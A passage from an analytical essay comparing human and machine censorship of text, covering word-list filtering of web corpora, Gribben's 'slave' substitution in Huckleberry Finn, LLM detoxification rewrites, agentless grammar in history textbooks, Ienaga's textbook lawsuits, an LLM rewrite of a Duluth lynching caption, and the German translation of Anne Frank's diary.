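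The researchers then estimated which variety of English each page used. The list had removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% for White-aligned English. The classifier was trained on tweets and census data, so it may be less reliable on web pages. It also could not identify who wrote a page, only the kind of English they seemed to use. Even so, the gap is too wide to dismiss. African American English made up just 0.07% of the remaining pages, so a model would have very little of it to learn from.

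C4's word list is old, and more recent findings are more mixed. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters over web pages from 2024 and counted how many sentences naming well-known men and women each filter removed. The C4 list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women and 2.3% of those naming Western men. Among people from formerly colonized countries or minorities, it removed 3.0% of the sentences naming women and 1.6% of those naming men. Three classifiers trained to detect toxic language or profanity each removed less than 1% of the sentences for every group.

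Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters make vulnerable groups less visible, women most of all. The word list does have this effect, but it changes the balance of the corpus only slightly. Women accounted for about 21.5% of the named people before filtering, so most of the imbalance came from the web itself. If mentions fell in proportion to the sentences removed, the list would have reduced women's share to about 21.2%.

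Quality filters cut much more, and in the opposite direction. One that favoured pages similar to those shared on Reddit removed 44.6% of the sentences naming Western men and 33.1% of those naming Western women. Developers who filter for good prose are cutting by taste, as Henrietta Bowdler did when she cut what bored her, and this can remove far more text than a list of bad words. It is also hard to find out which filters developers now use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports and found less and less detail over time. They list ten models, including GPT-4, whose reports mention no filtering for harm.

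In a newer audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared how four filters treated different groups in 72,659 sentences, each flagged by at least one of the filters. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5% for cisgender people, and 61.4% of those mentioning women, compared with 47.3% for men. A list of slurs had flagged slightly fewer of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than the cisgender ones (5.7%). Because every sentence in the set had already triggered a filter, these percentages don't measure how likely an ordinary sentence about a transgender person is to be removed. But they suggest that a list of sexual words is a poor guide to hostility, and that it often flags mentions of people whose identities writers describe in such words.

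The researchers also had two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decide which they would remove. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. That figure probably overstates how often filters are wrong, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Two students also can't represent all readers. Still, some of the errors are clear. One filter flagged a description of how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, while all four passed an advertisement for sexual webcam shows.

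## Replacing words

C4's word list discards a whole page because of a single word, but an editor can change the word and keep the page. In 2011, NewSouth Books published *Tom Sawyer* and *Huckleberry Finn* in one volume, edited by Alan Gribben, a Mark Twain scholar at Auburn University at Montgomery. Gribben replaced every use of the n-word with "slave". Publishers Weekly counted 219 uses of the slur in *Huckleberry Finn*, including the table of contents.

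The novel came out in the United States in 1885 but takes place in the 1840s. Its narrator, a poor white boy named Huck, travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. In his introduction, Gribben wrote that "slave" was "closest in meaning and implication" to the slur. He admitted that the text loses some of its "caustic sting", and it also loses some of its meaning. The lexicographer Orin Hargraves quotes both of Gribben's remarks in *Life on the Mississippi (Improved)*, published by Visual Thesaurus.

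### A legal condition and an insult

"Slave" describes a legal condition, which a person can leave, whereas white speakers used the slur for free and enslaved Black people alike. Dale McGowan points out in a blog post, *Screwing with Twain (a tangent)*, that the slur showed free Black people that their freedom made no difference to what white people thought of them. The writer David Bradley drew a similar distinction in a CBS television report, previewed in *"Huckleberry Finn" and the N-word debate* (2011). He said being a slave was "nothing for anybody to be ashamed of", whereas the slur "has to do with shame".

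Craig Hotchkiss of the Mark Twain House and Museum objected on the radio programme On the Media that when Twain published the book, slavery had been over for two decades and segregation was growing. The slur was still in use at that time.

The effect of the substitution depends on the line. Jim tells Huck about a one-legged man who "b'longs to old Misto Bradish". This man is a slave, so Gribben's word, "slave", is accurate, if redundant. But Hargraves argues that Jim uses the slur without contempt, as the ordinary word for a Black person in his dialect. So the substitution removes contempt from the white characters' speech, but it also makes Jim define his own people by their enslavement.

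Twain also used the word "slave" himself, as the novelist Lorrie Moore pointed out in an article that The Book Haven's *Teaching Huck Finn* (2011) quotes. Near the end of the novel, Tom Sawyer reveals that Jim's owner has freed him, shouting "He ain't no slave". The line depends on the word's exact legal meaning, but by then characters in Gribben's edition have used "slave" for Black people in general for hundreds of pages. A reader can't tell which uses are Twain's without another edition, because Gribben also put "slave" where Twain used a different word.

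### The free man from Ohio

Huck's father, Pap, is a violent drunk. In an early chapter he rages against the government because he has seen a Black man from Ohio with a gold watch and a very white shirt. People told Pap the man was a professor who spoke many languages and could vote in his home state. Pap swears he will never vote again.

In Twain's text, Pap calls the man "free" and then uses the slur. "Free" gives the man's legal status, and the slur shows how little Pap respects it. Replacing the slur with "slave" makes the phrase contradict itself. A writer on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog wondered how Gribben could justify the change in this passage, since it would be nonsensical and deny that free-born Black people existed at the time. Before the book came out, the newspaper company Voice Media Group tried the substitution on several passages and got "a free slave" and, a little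 later, a state where "they'd let that slave vote".

The printed edition has the same contradiction. Hargraves quotes its line, "There was a free slave there from Ohio", and calls "free slave" a "rather odd oxymoron". A reader might take it to mean a freed slave, which makes sense but gives the man a past in slavery that Twain did not give him. Hargraves adds that Pap, drunk and ranting, would hardly have avoided the offensive word.

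The change also spoils the satire. Pap can't compete with the professor in dress, learning or manners, so he relies on a word that puts every Black person beneath him. Later in the speech he asks why nobody has put the man up for auction. In Twain's version Pap wants to sell a free man, but if the man is a slave, the question is no longer outrageous by the standards of a slave state.

### Teachers who had stopped using the book

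Gribben had a practical reason for the edition. In 2009 he gave talks about *Tom Sawyer* at libraries across Alabama, and local teachers told him afterwards that they would love to teach it and *Huckleberry Finn* but felt they no longer could. He wrote in Publishers Weekly that some said their school districts prohibited it. He had long said "slave" when reading aloud to his own classes. One of his daughter's best friends, who was Black, had loathed *Huckleberry Finn* and could barely read it.

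Others described the same difficulty. The poet Sam Gwynn told the Book Haven that he could no longer teach the novel to second-year students after seeing how Black teenagers in the class reacted. The scholar Boyce Watkins, whose commentary appears in MPR News' *Another take on the Twain debate* (2011), wrote that as a Black teenager he would not have enjoyed hearing his teacher say the word 219 times in front of a class full of white students. Kevin Drum of the magazine *Mother Jones* thought most high school teachers could only use an expurgated version or drop the book, and of the two he preferred the expurgated version.

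Bowdler's defenders made the same argument from access, and it has the same gap here. Gribben had heard from teachers who sought him out, most of them in one state. According to *CBS 60 Minutes; "Huckleberry Finn" and the N-word debate*, the edition was for schools that already banned the novel, but nobody knew how many did.

Unlike Francis Jeffrey, who wanted Shakespeare's indecent lines out of print, Gribben and his publisher, NewSouth, did not want to replace the original. They planned a first printing of 7,500 copies, and every other edition stayed on sale. Independent Publisher's *The Controversy Hits the Television Airwaves* reports that NewSouth encouraged teachers who felt able to discuss the slur to keep using the original. NewSouth also suggested teaching the two versions side by side.

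The public reaction was out of proportion to the print run. *The Wall Street Journal* reported more than 55,000 posts on Twitter and Facebook in four days, according to *The N-Word Controversy*, on Alan Gribben's website. Gribben complained that many critics thought he was making the original unavailable or had removed all the racism from the book. He was right that they were mistaken, since the original was still available and his edition kept slavery and Pap's opinions.

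The better criticisms were about what pupils would no longer ask. Thomas Wortham, a Twain scholar who compared Gribben to Bowdler, said the new edition would not challenge children to ask why a boy like Huck uses such language. Shelley Fisher Fishkin, another Twain scholar, wanted to train teachers rather than change the book. Elaine Ray, whose Black daughter had been in a mostly white class that read the novel aloud, also wanted it taught intact, but only by a teacher who had prepared the class. Moore agreed with Gribben that the book could harm Black teenagers, but would have waited until college to teach it.

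Michiko Kakutani of *The New York Times* took a stricter view, calling authors' original texts "sacrosanct". That view is hard to apply to Twain, who had three people check *Huckleberry Finn* for outrages against public taste, according to the blogger Bill Peschel. Whether other people may make such changes after an author's death is a separate question.

*Remarks about using the n-word in the classroom* (2023), on Gribben's website, also quotes a letter from a Twain scholar who first opposed the edition but later wrote, "That word will always be toxic." This is only one letter, and Gribben, whose position it supports, chose it. The letter is also about whether the slur is bearable in class, which doesn't settle whether "slave" is a good replacement.

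### How a milder word changes a judgment

Psychologists have tested milder wording on texts simpler than novels. *Controlling the Narrative* (Walker et al., 2021) reports four studies, with 1,906 US residents, that varied one term in the description of an act. In an example from Kara-Yakoubian's *Euphemistic language can sway opinions while avoiding the reputational costs* (2021), Emily works at either a "slaughterhouse" or a "meat processing plant". Participants in the studies judged acts more favourably when the description used the agreeable term. They still considered both descriptions largely truthful, and trusted people who used such terms more than they trusted liars. Detailed information about the act reduced the effect of the wording but did not eliminate it.

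That last result partly supports Gribben, because a whole novel gives readers plenty of detail about slavery. However, *Euphemism as a powerful framing device that influences moral judgments* (2024) found, in experiments with 3,081 people, that mild terms for bribery and fraud made the acts seem less serious and reduced the wish to punish them. Prompting participants to translate the terms back into plain ones reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, so a preface like Gribben's might only partly correct a reader's impression.

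The effect can be modest. In *Euphemisms modulate the neural processing of norm violations*, Gorodnicheva, Monahhova and colleagues (2026) had 38 people rate wrongdoing from 0 to 5. The average was 4.09 with direct words and 3.61 with euphemisms, so readers still thought the acts were wrong. One of the pairs was "to lie" and "to conceal", but a person can conceal something without lying, by keeping quiet. Some of the difference may come from a change of meaning, as with "slave".

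None of these experiments used a slur or a character's speech, so they are indirect evidence about *Huckleberry Finn*. They tested whether mild words make a described wrong seem less serious, whereas in Pap's speech the slur is itself part of the wrong.

An older experiment suggests a better replacement. Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011), in *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, had 24 volunteers read aloud two strong swear words and euphemisms for them, of the "F-word" type, while electrodes on their fingers measured skin changes that accompany emotion. The swear words produced a stronger response, although everyone knew which words the euphemisms stood for. The researchers concluded that the form of a taboo word can cause distress apart from its meaning. If this also holds for racial slurs, which they did not test, printing "n-word" or a dash could have spared pupils some of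 the distress while leaving no doubt about what Pap said. It would have looked odd in a novel, but it would not have turned the free man from Ohio into a slave.

### Detoxification by machine

Researchers call the AI version of this editing detoxification. A model rewrites offensive, hateful or biased text in milder words, and developers then train another model on the result. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method meant to find and change the toxic parts of a text while preserving its meaning. They tried it on a public collection of hate speech.

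The method starts by prompting Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values". The prompt includes one example, in which "this is a terrible fact" becomes "this is a bad fact". Shao and colleagues describe this step as meaning-preserving, but the prompt contains no instruction to preserve the meaning.

While Qwen writes, a second program steers its choice of words. The researchers had trained an even smaller model on the hate speech, so that it would favour toxic words. Before each new token, the program compares the probabilities from the two models and calculates how far apart they are, a number written δ. It converts this into a strength α between 0 and 1:

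α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

The program then picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with Qwen, and lowers their scores:

new score = Qwen's score − α × |toxic model's score|

With a larger α, the program lowers the scores of more tokens and lowers each score further. If δ is 0.1, for example, α is about 0.09, and the program can lower the scores of up to 9% of the vocabulary. Where the two models agree, the program changes little. Qwen therefore rewrites the whole text, and the steering is strongest in the toxic parts.

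Finally, the program generates 18 versions of each text, at six settings that range from cautious to adventurous wording, and chooses the one with the best combined score:

score = ½ × (1 − toxicity) + ½ × similarity

Detoxify, an automatic classifier, produces the toxicity figure. For similarity, an embedding model represents the original and the rewrite as vectors, or lists of numbers, and the program measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A value of 1 means that the directions match.

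### What the fall in toxicity measures

To test the rewritten texts, Shao and colleagues trained several models further on 640 of them. They then gave each model the beginnings of statements about social groups and had it generate 25 short continuations of each. The toxicity probability is the share of beginnings for which Detoxify scored at least one of the 25 continuations above 0.5. For GPT2-XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, the training cut this probability by two-thirds, from 0.54 to 0.18. The paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score of the best earlier methods.

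This is a large improvement, and the method also worked on newer models. LLaMA3.1-8B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.20. Its accuracy on a general knowledge test dropped from 47.2% to 44.2%, whereas GPT2-XL lost one point. GPT2-XL's continuations also became more repetitive, with less than half as many distinct three-word sequences for their length.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about pretraining. Training a finished model on a few hundred more texts is very different from pretraining one on billions of pages. The experiment also used Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to score the trained models, so any toxicity it missed could go undetected both times. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) questioned how meaningful further improvements are once such scores approach zero, since the scores come from an imperfect classifier.

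The evidence that the rewrites keep the original meaning is weaker. In a simpler version of the method with three candidates per text, the average similarity was 0.87. Steering greatly reduced the toxicity of the trained model but left similarity almost unchanged, at 0.847 compared with 0.845 without it. Either steering removes toxicity without losing meaning, or the similarity score can't detect the loss. Some of the paper's examples suggest the second explanation.

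| Original text | Rewrite | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| An obscene complaint that foreigners infuriate the writer | "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on." | The opinion is reversed |
| A threat to stab a Muslim family | "Every time I see your family, I just want to intervene harshly." | The stabbing and the religion are gone |
| A claim that Jews are in charge, using a slur | "the Jews have taken control" | The slur is gone but the conspiracy theory remains |

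Like Gribben's edition, the last rewrite removes a slur and leaves the prejudice. Leaving the prejudice can be defensible in a novel, because the reader still meets Pap's views and can judge them. But the rewrite trains a model on an antisemitic claim in polite language, which a toxicity classifier is less likely to flag.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can weaken sarcasm, emotional intensity and tone, and that they relied mainly on automatic measures. They checked rewrites by hand for refusals and stock answers and found none, but did not have people systematically compare the rewrites with the originals.

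### Would the score catch "free slave"?

The similarity score probably wouldn't reveal a contradiction in Pap's speech. The speech is long, and the two versions would share nearly all their words, so their similarity score would be high. A low score wouldn't necessarily help either, because the program has no minimum and picks the best of the 18 versions even if all of them are wrong. No step in the method checks whether a sentence contradicts itself.

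The program can also rank a wrong version above an accurate one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "a free Black man" has a toxicity of 0.15 and a similarity of 0.97, while "a free slave" has 0.05 and 0.93. The accurate version then scores 0.91 and the contradictory one 0.94. This could happen if Detoxify gives a higher toxicity score to text simply because it contains the word "Black", much as the filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited often flagged mentions of transgender people.

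Qwen chooses each word in context, so after "free" it might well write "Black man" and avoid the contradiction "free slave" that Gribben's rule produces. But its other changes would be harder to trace, because a rewriting model may change any word, whereas a reader who knows Gribben's rule can suspect that any "slave" in the book is a replacement.

A test that compared specific claims would be more likely than a general similarity score to catch an error like "free slave". It could check whether the man from Ohio is free in both versions. A careful human reader should notice the error too, but might not. Gribben went back to Twain's manuscripts to prepare his edition and still printed the phrase.

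## Retelling with a lesson: textbooks and explanatory rewrites

Gribben kept nearly all of Twain's sentences, so anyone with another edition can find what he changed. A school textbook retells events in its own sentences, and so does a model that turns a web page into a classroom script. Such a retelling can keep its subject and contain nothing plainly false, yet still mislead readers about who did what and why.

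### Slaves as "workers"

In 2015 Coby Burren, a 15-year-old student near Houston, photographed a caption in his McGraw-Hill geography textbook and sent it to his mother. According to the caption, the Atlantic slave trade "brought millions of workers from Africa to the southern United States". The Texas Tribune (2015) quoted Coby's comment, "We was real hard workers wasn't we". His mother, Roni Dean-Burren, posted a video about the book that drew more than 1.7 million views in a few days.

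The caption softens slavery by calling enslaved people "workers". They did work, so the word is not exactly false, but it normally means people who agreed to a job and are paid for it. *'Workers' or slaves?* by Wang describes posts in which Dean-Burren pointed out that the section's heading, "Patterns of Immigration", encouraged the same reading. The book also mentioned Europeans who came as indentured servants "to work for little or no pay", according to the Prindle Institute (2016). A pupil who compared the two passages might conclude that the Europeans worked on worse terms.

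The caption also omits the captors, ship captains and buyers, because its subject is the slave trade, which "brought" the workers. The sentence is in the active voice, so teaching pupils to look out for passives would not have helped them notice the omission.

People arguing about an offensive word can easily leave an ordinary error uncorrected. McGraw-Hill agreed within a day or so to describe a forced migration and slave labour, but the correction it announced did not mention the numbers, which were also wrong. Most of the Africans whom traders shipped across the Atlantic went to Brazil and the Caribbean, and only a few hundred thousand landed in what became the United States.

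The evidence points more towards carelessness than towards revisionist history, which is what Dean-Burren called the caption. Michels notes in *How Texas Failed to Catch a Geography Textbook's Glaring Slavery Error* that the state curriculum did not describe enslaved people as workers. The publisher's chief executive said that no reviewer inside or outside the company had raised concerns. The state board had received over 1,500 emails about the new books in a single week. Even the Texas Freedom Network, which checks textbooks for political bias, had reviewed this one and missed the word because its reviewers were concentrating on climate science and religion. A toxicity classifier would presumably have missed it too, since "workers" is an inoffensive word.

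### Sentences without a culprit

A Houghton Mifflin Harcourt textbook that Texas schools also began using that year did use the word "slaves". In *How Texas Teaches History*, Rockmore (2015), who teaches writing at Dartmouth College, objected to its grammar. The book told pupils that some slaves reported kind treatment by their masters, and that some slaveholders provided adequate food and clothing. It then stated that "whippings, brandings, and even worse torture" were part of American slavery. The passage attributes the kind treatment to masters but doesn't identify who carried out the whippings. Elsewhere, the book said that families "were often broken apart" by sales. Rockmore suggested saying that slave owners broke them apart.

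The book also described severe treatment as "very common", so it did not present kindness as the rule. Rockmore worked from excerpts on the website Jezebel, and other pages may have been better. Her examples still show how a writer can admit a wrong while hiding the agent, the linguistic term for whoever did it. Writers can do this in several ways.

| Construction | Example | What the reader has to guess |
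|---|---|---|
| Passive with no agent | Families "were often broken apart" | Who sold the family members |
| Noun instead of a verb | "Whippings, brandings" | Who whipped and branded whom |
| Verb that needs no cause | "A man died" | Whether anyone killed him |
| Abstraction as the subject | The slave trade "brought" workers | Who captured, shipped and bought them |

Jimenez (2020), in *Race, Discrimination, and the Passive Voice*, looked for such sentences in 50 American schoolbooks from 1860 to 2016. He found that their writers tended to use the active voice for violence against white people and the passive for violence by white Americans against others. In one book from 2001, hundreds of Native American men, women and children "were killed", while a page later two chiefs "killed Custer and all of his men". In a book from 2002, 120,000 Japanese "were moved from their homes to relocation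 camps" in the United States, while Spanish troopers in an earlier war "forced some 300,000 Cubans into concentration camps".

Jimenez chose most of the books from one university library and does not claim that they represent all American textbooks. A writer may also use the passive voice simply to keep attention on the victims, but that is a hard way to explain the contrast within a single book.

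An experiment suggests that leaving out the agent affects blame more than using the passive voice does. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 people a short news story about a police killing and varied the grammar. "A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer" did not significantly change blame compared with the active version. When the sentences named no agent and referred to an "officer-involved shooting", the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible fell by nine percentage points, or 13%. Some of that fall may come from the police jargon, since the sentences that left out the agent also used it.

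Participants retold the story a few minutes later. Of those who had read the active version, 92% said explicitly that an officer had shot or killed the man, and the figure was 16 points lower among those who had read that he "died". Participants also tended to copy the kind of sentence they had read, even when they had understood what happened. Moreno-Medina and colleagues tested only human readers, but a language model in pretraining mostly learns to copy sentence patterns, so evasive grammar in a corpus could well spread to the model's own accounts.

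### What a ministry asked a historian to write

Nobody outside the publisher sees the earlier drafts of most textbooks, but the Japanese historian Saburo Ienaga made some of his public by suing the government. Japanese schools could use only textbooks approved by the Ministry of Education, which could require amendments before approving a book. It could also suggest improvements, which the author was free to refuse. The Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning whether or not a Minister of Education's opinions for improvement* (1997) sets out what Ienaga wrote in his high school textbook, what officials asked for, and often what he finally printed.

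One dispute concerned Nanjing, the Chinese city that Japanese forces captured in 1937. Ienaga's draft said that immediately after occupying it, "Japanese troops killed a great number of Chinese soldiers and citizens". An official objected that readers might think the army had ordered the killing. He proposed writing that the victims "were involved in the turmoil and killed", which doesn't say who killed them. His alternative mentioned the troops but stated only that people "are said" to have been killed.

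Ienaga refused both. In the version he printed, Japanese troops fought fierce battles, occupied the city "in a state of excitement", and killed a great number of people. This version kept the troops as the killers but added a cause. A pupil would probably take the massacre for an outburst after hard fighting, an excuse the draft had not offered. The Tokyo High Court ruled the ministry's demand unlawful because it had led him to add the phrase about excitement.

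The phrase was harder to remove than to insert. In 1982 Ienaga's publisher applied to remove it under a procedure for correcting errors, but the ministry would not accept the application. The Supreme Court upheld this refusal, ruling that the procedure was for obvious mistakes such as misprints, not disputed history.

The ministry also tried to soften the word for Japan's invasion of China. The Spokesman-Review, an American newspaper, reported that officials disliked the "negative ethical connotations" of "aggression" and wanted "military advance" instead. An army can also advance in a defensive campaign, so the change would have removed the judgment about who was in the wrong. The newspaper describes this as an order, but according to the Supreme Court it was only advice, and Ienaga kept his wording.

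He had less success with Korea, where Japan and China fought a war in 1894. His draft mentioned that "anti-Japan movements by Korean people often occurred" there. The ministry wanted this deleted because teachers would not know which movements he meant. He instead printed that the Japanese army was "often unable to obtain cooperation from local citizens" in labour and supplies, which presented resistance as a lack of help. The court nevertheless found the ministry's request reasonable, and one judge argued that the new sentence described a different event, the refusal of Koreans to hand over food, horses and labour. If so, pupils no longer read about the anti-Japan movements.

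Two other demands led to cuts. The ministry accepted that Japanese soldiers had raped Chinese women, but objected to mentioning it because soldiers had done so in many wars. The court took the passage to be about North China and allowed the demand, noting that scholars had not shown the assaults there to be unusually frequent or cruel. The ministry also made Ienaga remove a passage on Unit 731, a Japanese germ-warfare unit that killed people in experiments, because it was "too early" to teach the subject. By then 36 books and other works on the unit had appeared, and no scholar was known to deny its existence. The American Historical Association (1997) reported that the judges ruled this demand unlawful by three votes to two. The courts had by then found fault with four of the ministry's demands but upheld the screening system.

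The hardest case to judge is Okinawa, where about 160,000 local people died in the 1945 battle. Ienaga wrote that the victims included "many who were killed by the Japanese Army". The ministry asked him to add the mass suicides, which it considered the largest group of deaths, but did not ask him to remove the army's killings. The printed sentence therefore began with people "killed by bombing or driven to mass suicides" and mentioned the army's killings afterwards.

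The addition was true, and the court found that most scholars regarded the suicides as an essential part of the battle. But the addition also moved the army's killings to the end of a longer list. The phrase "driven to" doesn't identify who drove people to suicide, although scholars counted the army's presence and pressure among the causes. An accurate addition can shift the blame without removing any facts, so a check only for omissions would miss the change.

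### The Lost Cause in schoolbooks

The Lost Cause is an account of the American Civil War (1861–65) that favours the Confederacy, the slaveholding states that tried to leave the United States and lost. It presents their cause as noble, plays down slavery as the reason for the war, and portrays slaveholders as kind. In *A Measuring Rod to Test Text Books*, a pamphlet published by the United Confederate Veterans, Rutherford (1920) recommended against any schoolbook that did not promote this view.

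Pressure from Southern organizations was only part of the reason for such books. Jimenez, drawing on the historian Peter Novick, explains that Northern historians also accepted a softer picture of slavery after the war because they wanted white Northerners and Southerners to reconcile. One 1937 schoolbook claimed that Black people preferred slavery to supporting themselves, which presents preference rather than force as the cause of slavery. In Jimenez's sample, 32% of the books discussed the suffering of white Southerners and 24% discussed that of Black people.

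A retelling can also change a cause more subtly. The curriculum that Texas adopted in 2010 listed "sectionalism" and "states' rights" among the causes of the Civil War, alongside slavery. The Southern states did invoke their rights, but the right they most wanted to protect was the right to own slaves. In declaring its reasons for seceding, Mississippi described its position as "thoroughly identified with the institution of slavery". Listing states' rights separately from slavery makes it look like an alternative cause.

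False balance gives two explanations equal standing when the evidence favours one. Jimenez quotes a 1922 high school history by Charles and Mary Beard, which described how Black workers had lost ground in industry. The Beards wrote that the workers' "friends" blamed discrimination and their "critics" blamed "their lack of aptitude". This may accurately report what people said at the time, but attributing the first explanation to "friends" makes it sound like a favour to the workers. The Beards had good evidence of discrimination, since the same passage mentioned that the South had almost entirely excluded Black people from voting and put them in separate railway cars.

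Jimenez also quotes an 1899 textbook in which poor white Southerners "were still further burdened with taxes assessed by negroes and northern adventurers". The textbook's author used the passive voice but still made clear whom to blame.

### A postcard from Duluth

Maini and colleagues' pipeline produces similar text, since its prompts call for retellings that explain why a subject is sensitive. They printed one source page and the beginning of its rewrite as a "representative" example. The page was a caption for a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, with a little clutter from the website. In the rewrite, a child asks a parent about the picture.

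| On the source page | In the printed part of the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Duluth, Minnesota | "Our country" |
| 1920 | "A long time ago" |
| Three victims | "Some people" |
| The victims were Black | Not stated, though the parent mentions racism |
| Two are still hanging and the third is on the ground | "Some people hanging from trees" |
| The word "lynching" | Kept, with no definition |
| Postcards of lynchings were popular souvenirs | Only "a postcard" remains |
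| Category: "Lynchings, Massacres, and Race Riots" | Missing |
| Public-domain notice and invitation to comment | Missing, and no loss |

The excerpt stops early, and some of these facts may appear later in the conversation. The printed part still identifies the event as a lynching and mentions a postcard, but every other specific fact about the event has become vague or disappeared.

The rewrite's worst omission is probably the souvenirs. A few people might commit a murder, but pictures of murders sell widely only when many people see nothing shameful in buying them. According to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Duluth Lynchings*, dozens of white men stood smiling for the photograph that became the postcard, and the crowd numbered about 10,000. Readers get a hint of all this from the caption's one sentence about souvenirs, but the parent in the rewrite speaks only of "some people" who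 did "very hurtful things".

"Hurtful things" is a euphemism for killing that a child could also use for name-calling, and nobody in the excerpt says that the victims died. The parent then explains the motive as a lack of respect for "people who are different from us". A Black parent would be unlikely to use that phrase, because it assumes that the family, and perhaps the reader, does not belong to the group the mob attacked.

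The source is also unclear. Its caption describes the victims as "still hanging" and omits who hanged them. The rewrite at least uses active verbs and includes human agents, though vague ones. It would pass most of Rockmore's tests for clear writing, but it contains less information than the caption.

### The trees and the motive

The source does not mention trees, and there were none. The mob threw a rope over a light pole at a street corner, according to the Minnesota Historical Society. A headline in the next day's Duluth Herald article, *Infuriated Mob Takes Three Negroes from Police Station* (1920), also mentions a light pole. A note on the back of a surviving postcard reads "hanged to a pole"; the postcard appears on Without Sanctuary, a website of lynching photographs.

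Llama presumably added the trees because so many accounts of other lynchings include them. The child who mentions them might have misremembered the picture, but the parent does not correct the child. The error is easy to miss because the sentence would be true of many lynchings, and readers cannot check it because the rewrite leaves out the place and date.

The change also makes the event seem more typical than it was. The Minnesota Historical Society begins its article by noting that many people think lynching happened only in the South. A page about a Northern city could correct that belief, but a dialogue about people hanging from trees somewhere in "our country" does not.

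The rewrite also adds a motive, which the caption doesn't give. The parent calls it "a very complex issue" that is "often connected to racism and a lack of understanding". The parent is right about racism, and mentioning it is the most useful thing the rewrite adds. "Lack of understanding" fits the history less well. A white couple had claimed that Black circus workers robbed them and raped the woman, but a doctor who examined her found no evidence of rape. Louis Dondino drove around town gathering a mob, which broke into the jail, held a mock trial and killed Elias Clayton, Elmer Jackson and Isaac McGhie. The public safety official had not told the police to stop the rioters by force.

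The mob acted on a false accusation, and the authorities failed to protect their prisoners, though better understanding between neighbours might have helped. The courts sent three men to prison for rioting but punished none of the killers for murder. Max Mason, a Black man, served four years for the supposed rape. Minnesota pardoned him in 2020, long after his death.

None of this was in the caption, so it would be unfair to expect the rewriting model to include it. But with so little information, the model should not have given a cause, or should have named only racism, which the caption's mention of Black victims supports.

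Keeping close to a source is also risky because the source may be false. Without Sanctuary has another postcard of the same lynching on which somebody etched "for rape" and the wrong date, October 1919. A faithful paraphrase of that inscription would repeat the lie the mob used as its excuse. An explanatory rewrite could correct the inscription if the rewriting model had the correct history from its training or could look it up.

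### The case for explaining

Rewriting keeps a subject that a strict filter would drop. Maini and colleagues wanted a model to learn about events such as the Holocaust and also how terrible they were. The Duluth caption would not have taught the second part well. It mentions popular souvenirs in the same flat tone as the public-domain notice, then invites readers to join the conversation. A model trained on enough pages like this might learn to describe a lynching as a collector's item. The rewrite makes clear that the killings were wrong and that racism contributed to them.

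Some evidence also suggests that explanations make models safer. In Maini and colleagues' ablation, the attack success rate after benign finetuning was 38.8% for a model trained on the original web pages and 43.8% for one trained only on the safest pages. When rewritten pages were added to the safe ones, the rate fell to 33.6%. So adding explanatory rewrites seems to work better than only removing unsafe pages, and somewhat better than keeping the original text.

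These results are for whole datasets, so they don't show which part of a rewrite helped. The model may have learned from the parent's disapproval, from the calm tone, or just from training on difficult subjects in a new form. Nothing suggests that leaving out Duluth, 1920, or the number of victims helped. Maini and colleagues did not test rewrites that kept every such detail and added the same moral.

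Such a rewrite would not be hard to produce. A parent could say that the postcard shows three Black victims of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, that people used to buy such pictures as souvenirs, and that this was racist and cruel. A 12-year-old could follow this explanation, which is shorter than the printed dialogue and keeps the facts that make the lesson convincing.

### What one example can prove

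The Duluth rewrite shows that the method can lose central facts and invent a false one, even when the prompt calls for keeping the core ideas. Later lines of the conversation could have restored the place and the date, but the detail about the trees would still be false. The developers chose this example to demonstrate that their approach worked, so they either did not notice the false detail or did not think it mattered.

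One page cannot show how often this happens. A model rewriting a caption of a few sentences has little to work with and is likely to add material, whereas a rewrite of a long article might keep most of its facts. The form matters too, because a worried parent has more reason to be vague than the narrator of a textbook chapter. The developers call the example "representative", but they did not measure faithfulness, so their paper doesn't show whether the light pole was an exception.

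## Censored translations

The Duluth rewrite and its source are both in English, so anyone who has the two texts can compare them. Most readers of a translation can't do that, and even those who know both languages find changes hard to spot. A translator replaces every word, so an altered sentence doesn't stand out from untouched ones. Good translators also routinely depart from the literal meaning to make a joke work or an idiom sound natural, and a softened insult can look like one of these departures. Few readers will notice that a sentence has been cut if the ones around it still connect.

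### A joke about German

Anne Frank kept her diary in Dutch while hiding from the Nazis in Amsterdam. Her father, Otto, survived the war and commissioned the journalist Anneliese Schütz to translate the diary into German. According to the Anne Frank House, Schütz began in the winter of 1945–46. The German edition came out in 1950.

Anne Frank wrote mock house rules for the hiding place, and one of them allowed people to speak any civilized language, "therefore no German". The first German edition changed the ending to "but quietly". That is a sensible rule for people in hiding, so a German reader had no reason to suspect a missing joke. Anne also wrote that there was no greater enmity in the world than between Germans and Jews. The German edition changed "Germans" to "these Germans", which seems to limit the enmity to the Nazis and their supporters.

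No censor ordered these changes. Schütz later explained that a book for sale in Germany should not insult Germans. Otto Frank thought "these Germans" was closer to what his daughter had meant, because she did not judge all Germans alike. He knew her and may have been right. A harsher book might also have had fewer readers in Germany, where it was especially important that people read it. But German readers got her father's view of what she meant and couldn't distinguish it from her own words.

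Schütz was not responsible for every difference between the editions. The Anne Frank Fonds, the foundation that Otto Frank set up, points out that she did not work from the published Dutch book. Some softening also came before any translation. *The Translation of Anne Frank*, a post on the blog From the Heart of Europe, compares several editions and concludes that the diary's original editors protected the reputation of the dentist who shared Anne's room, starting with her first mention of him.

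### A true nature for women

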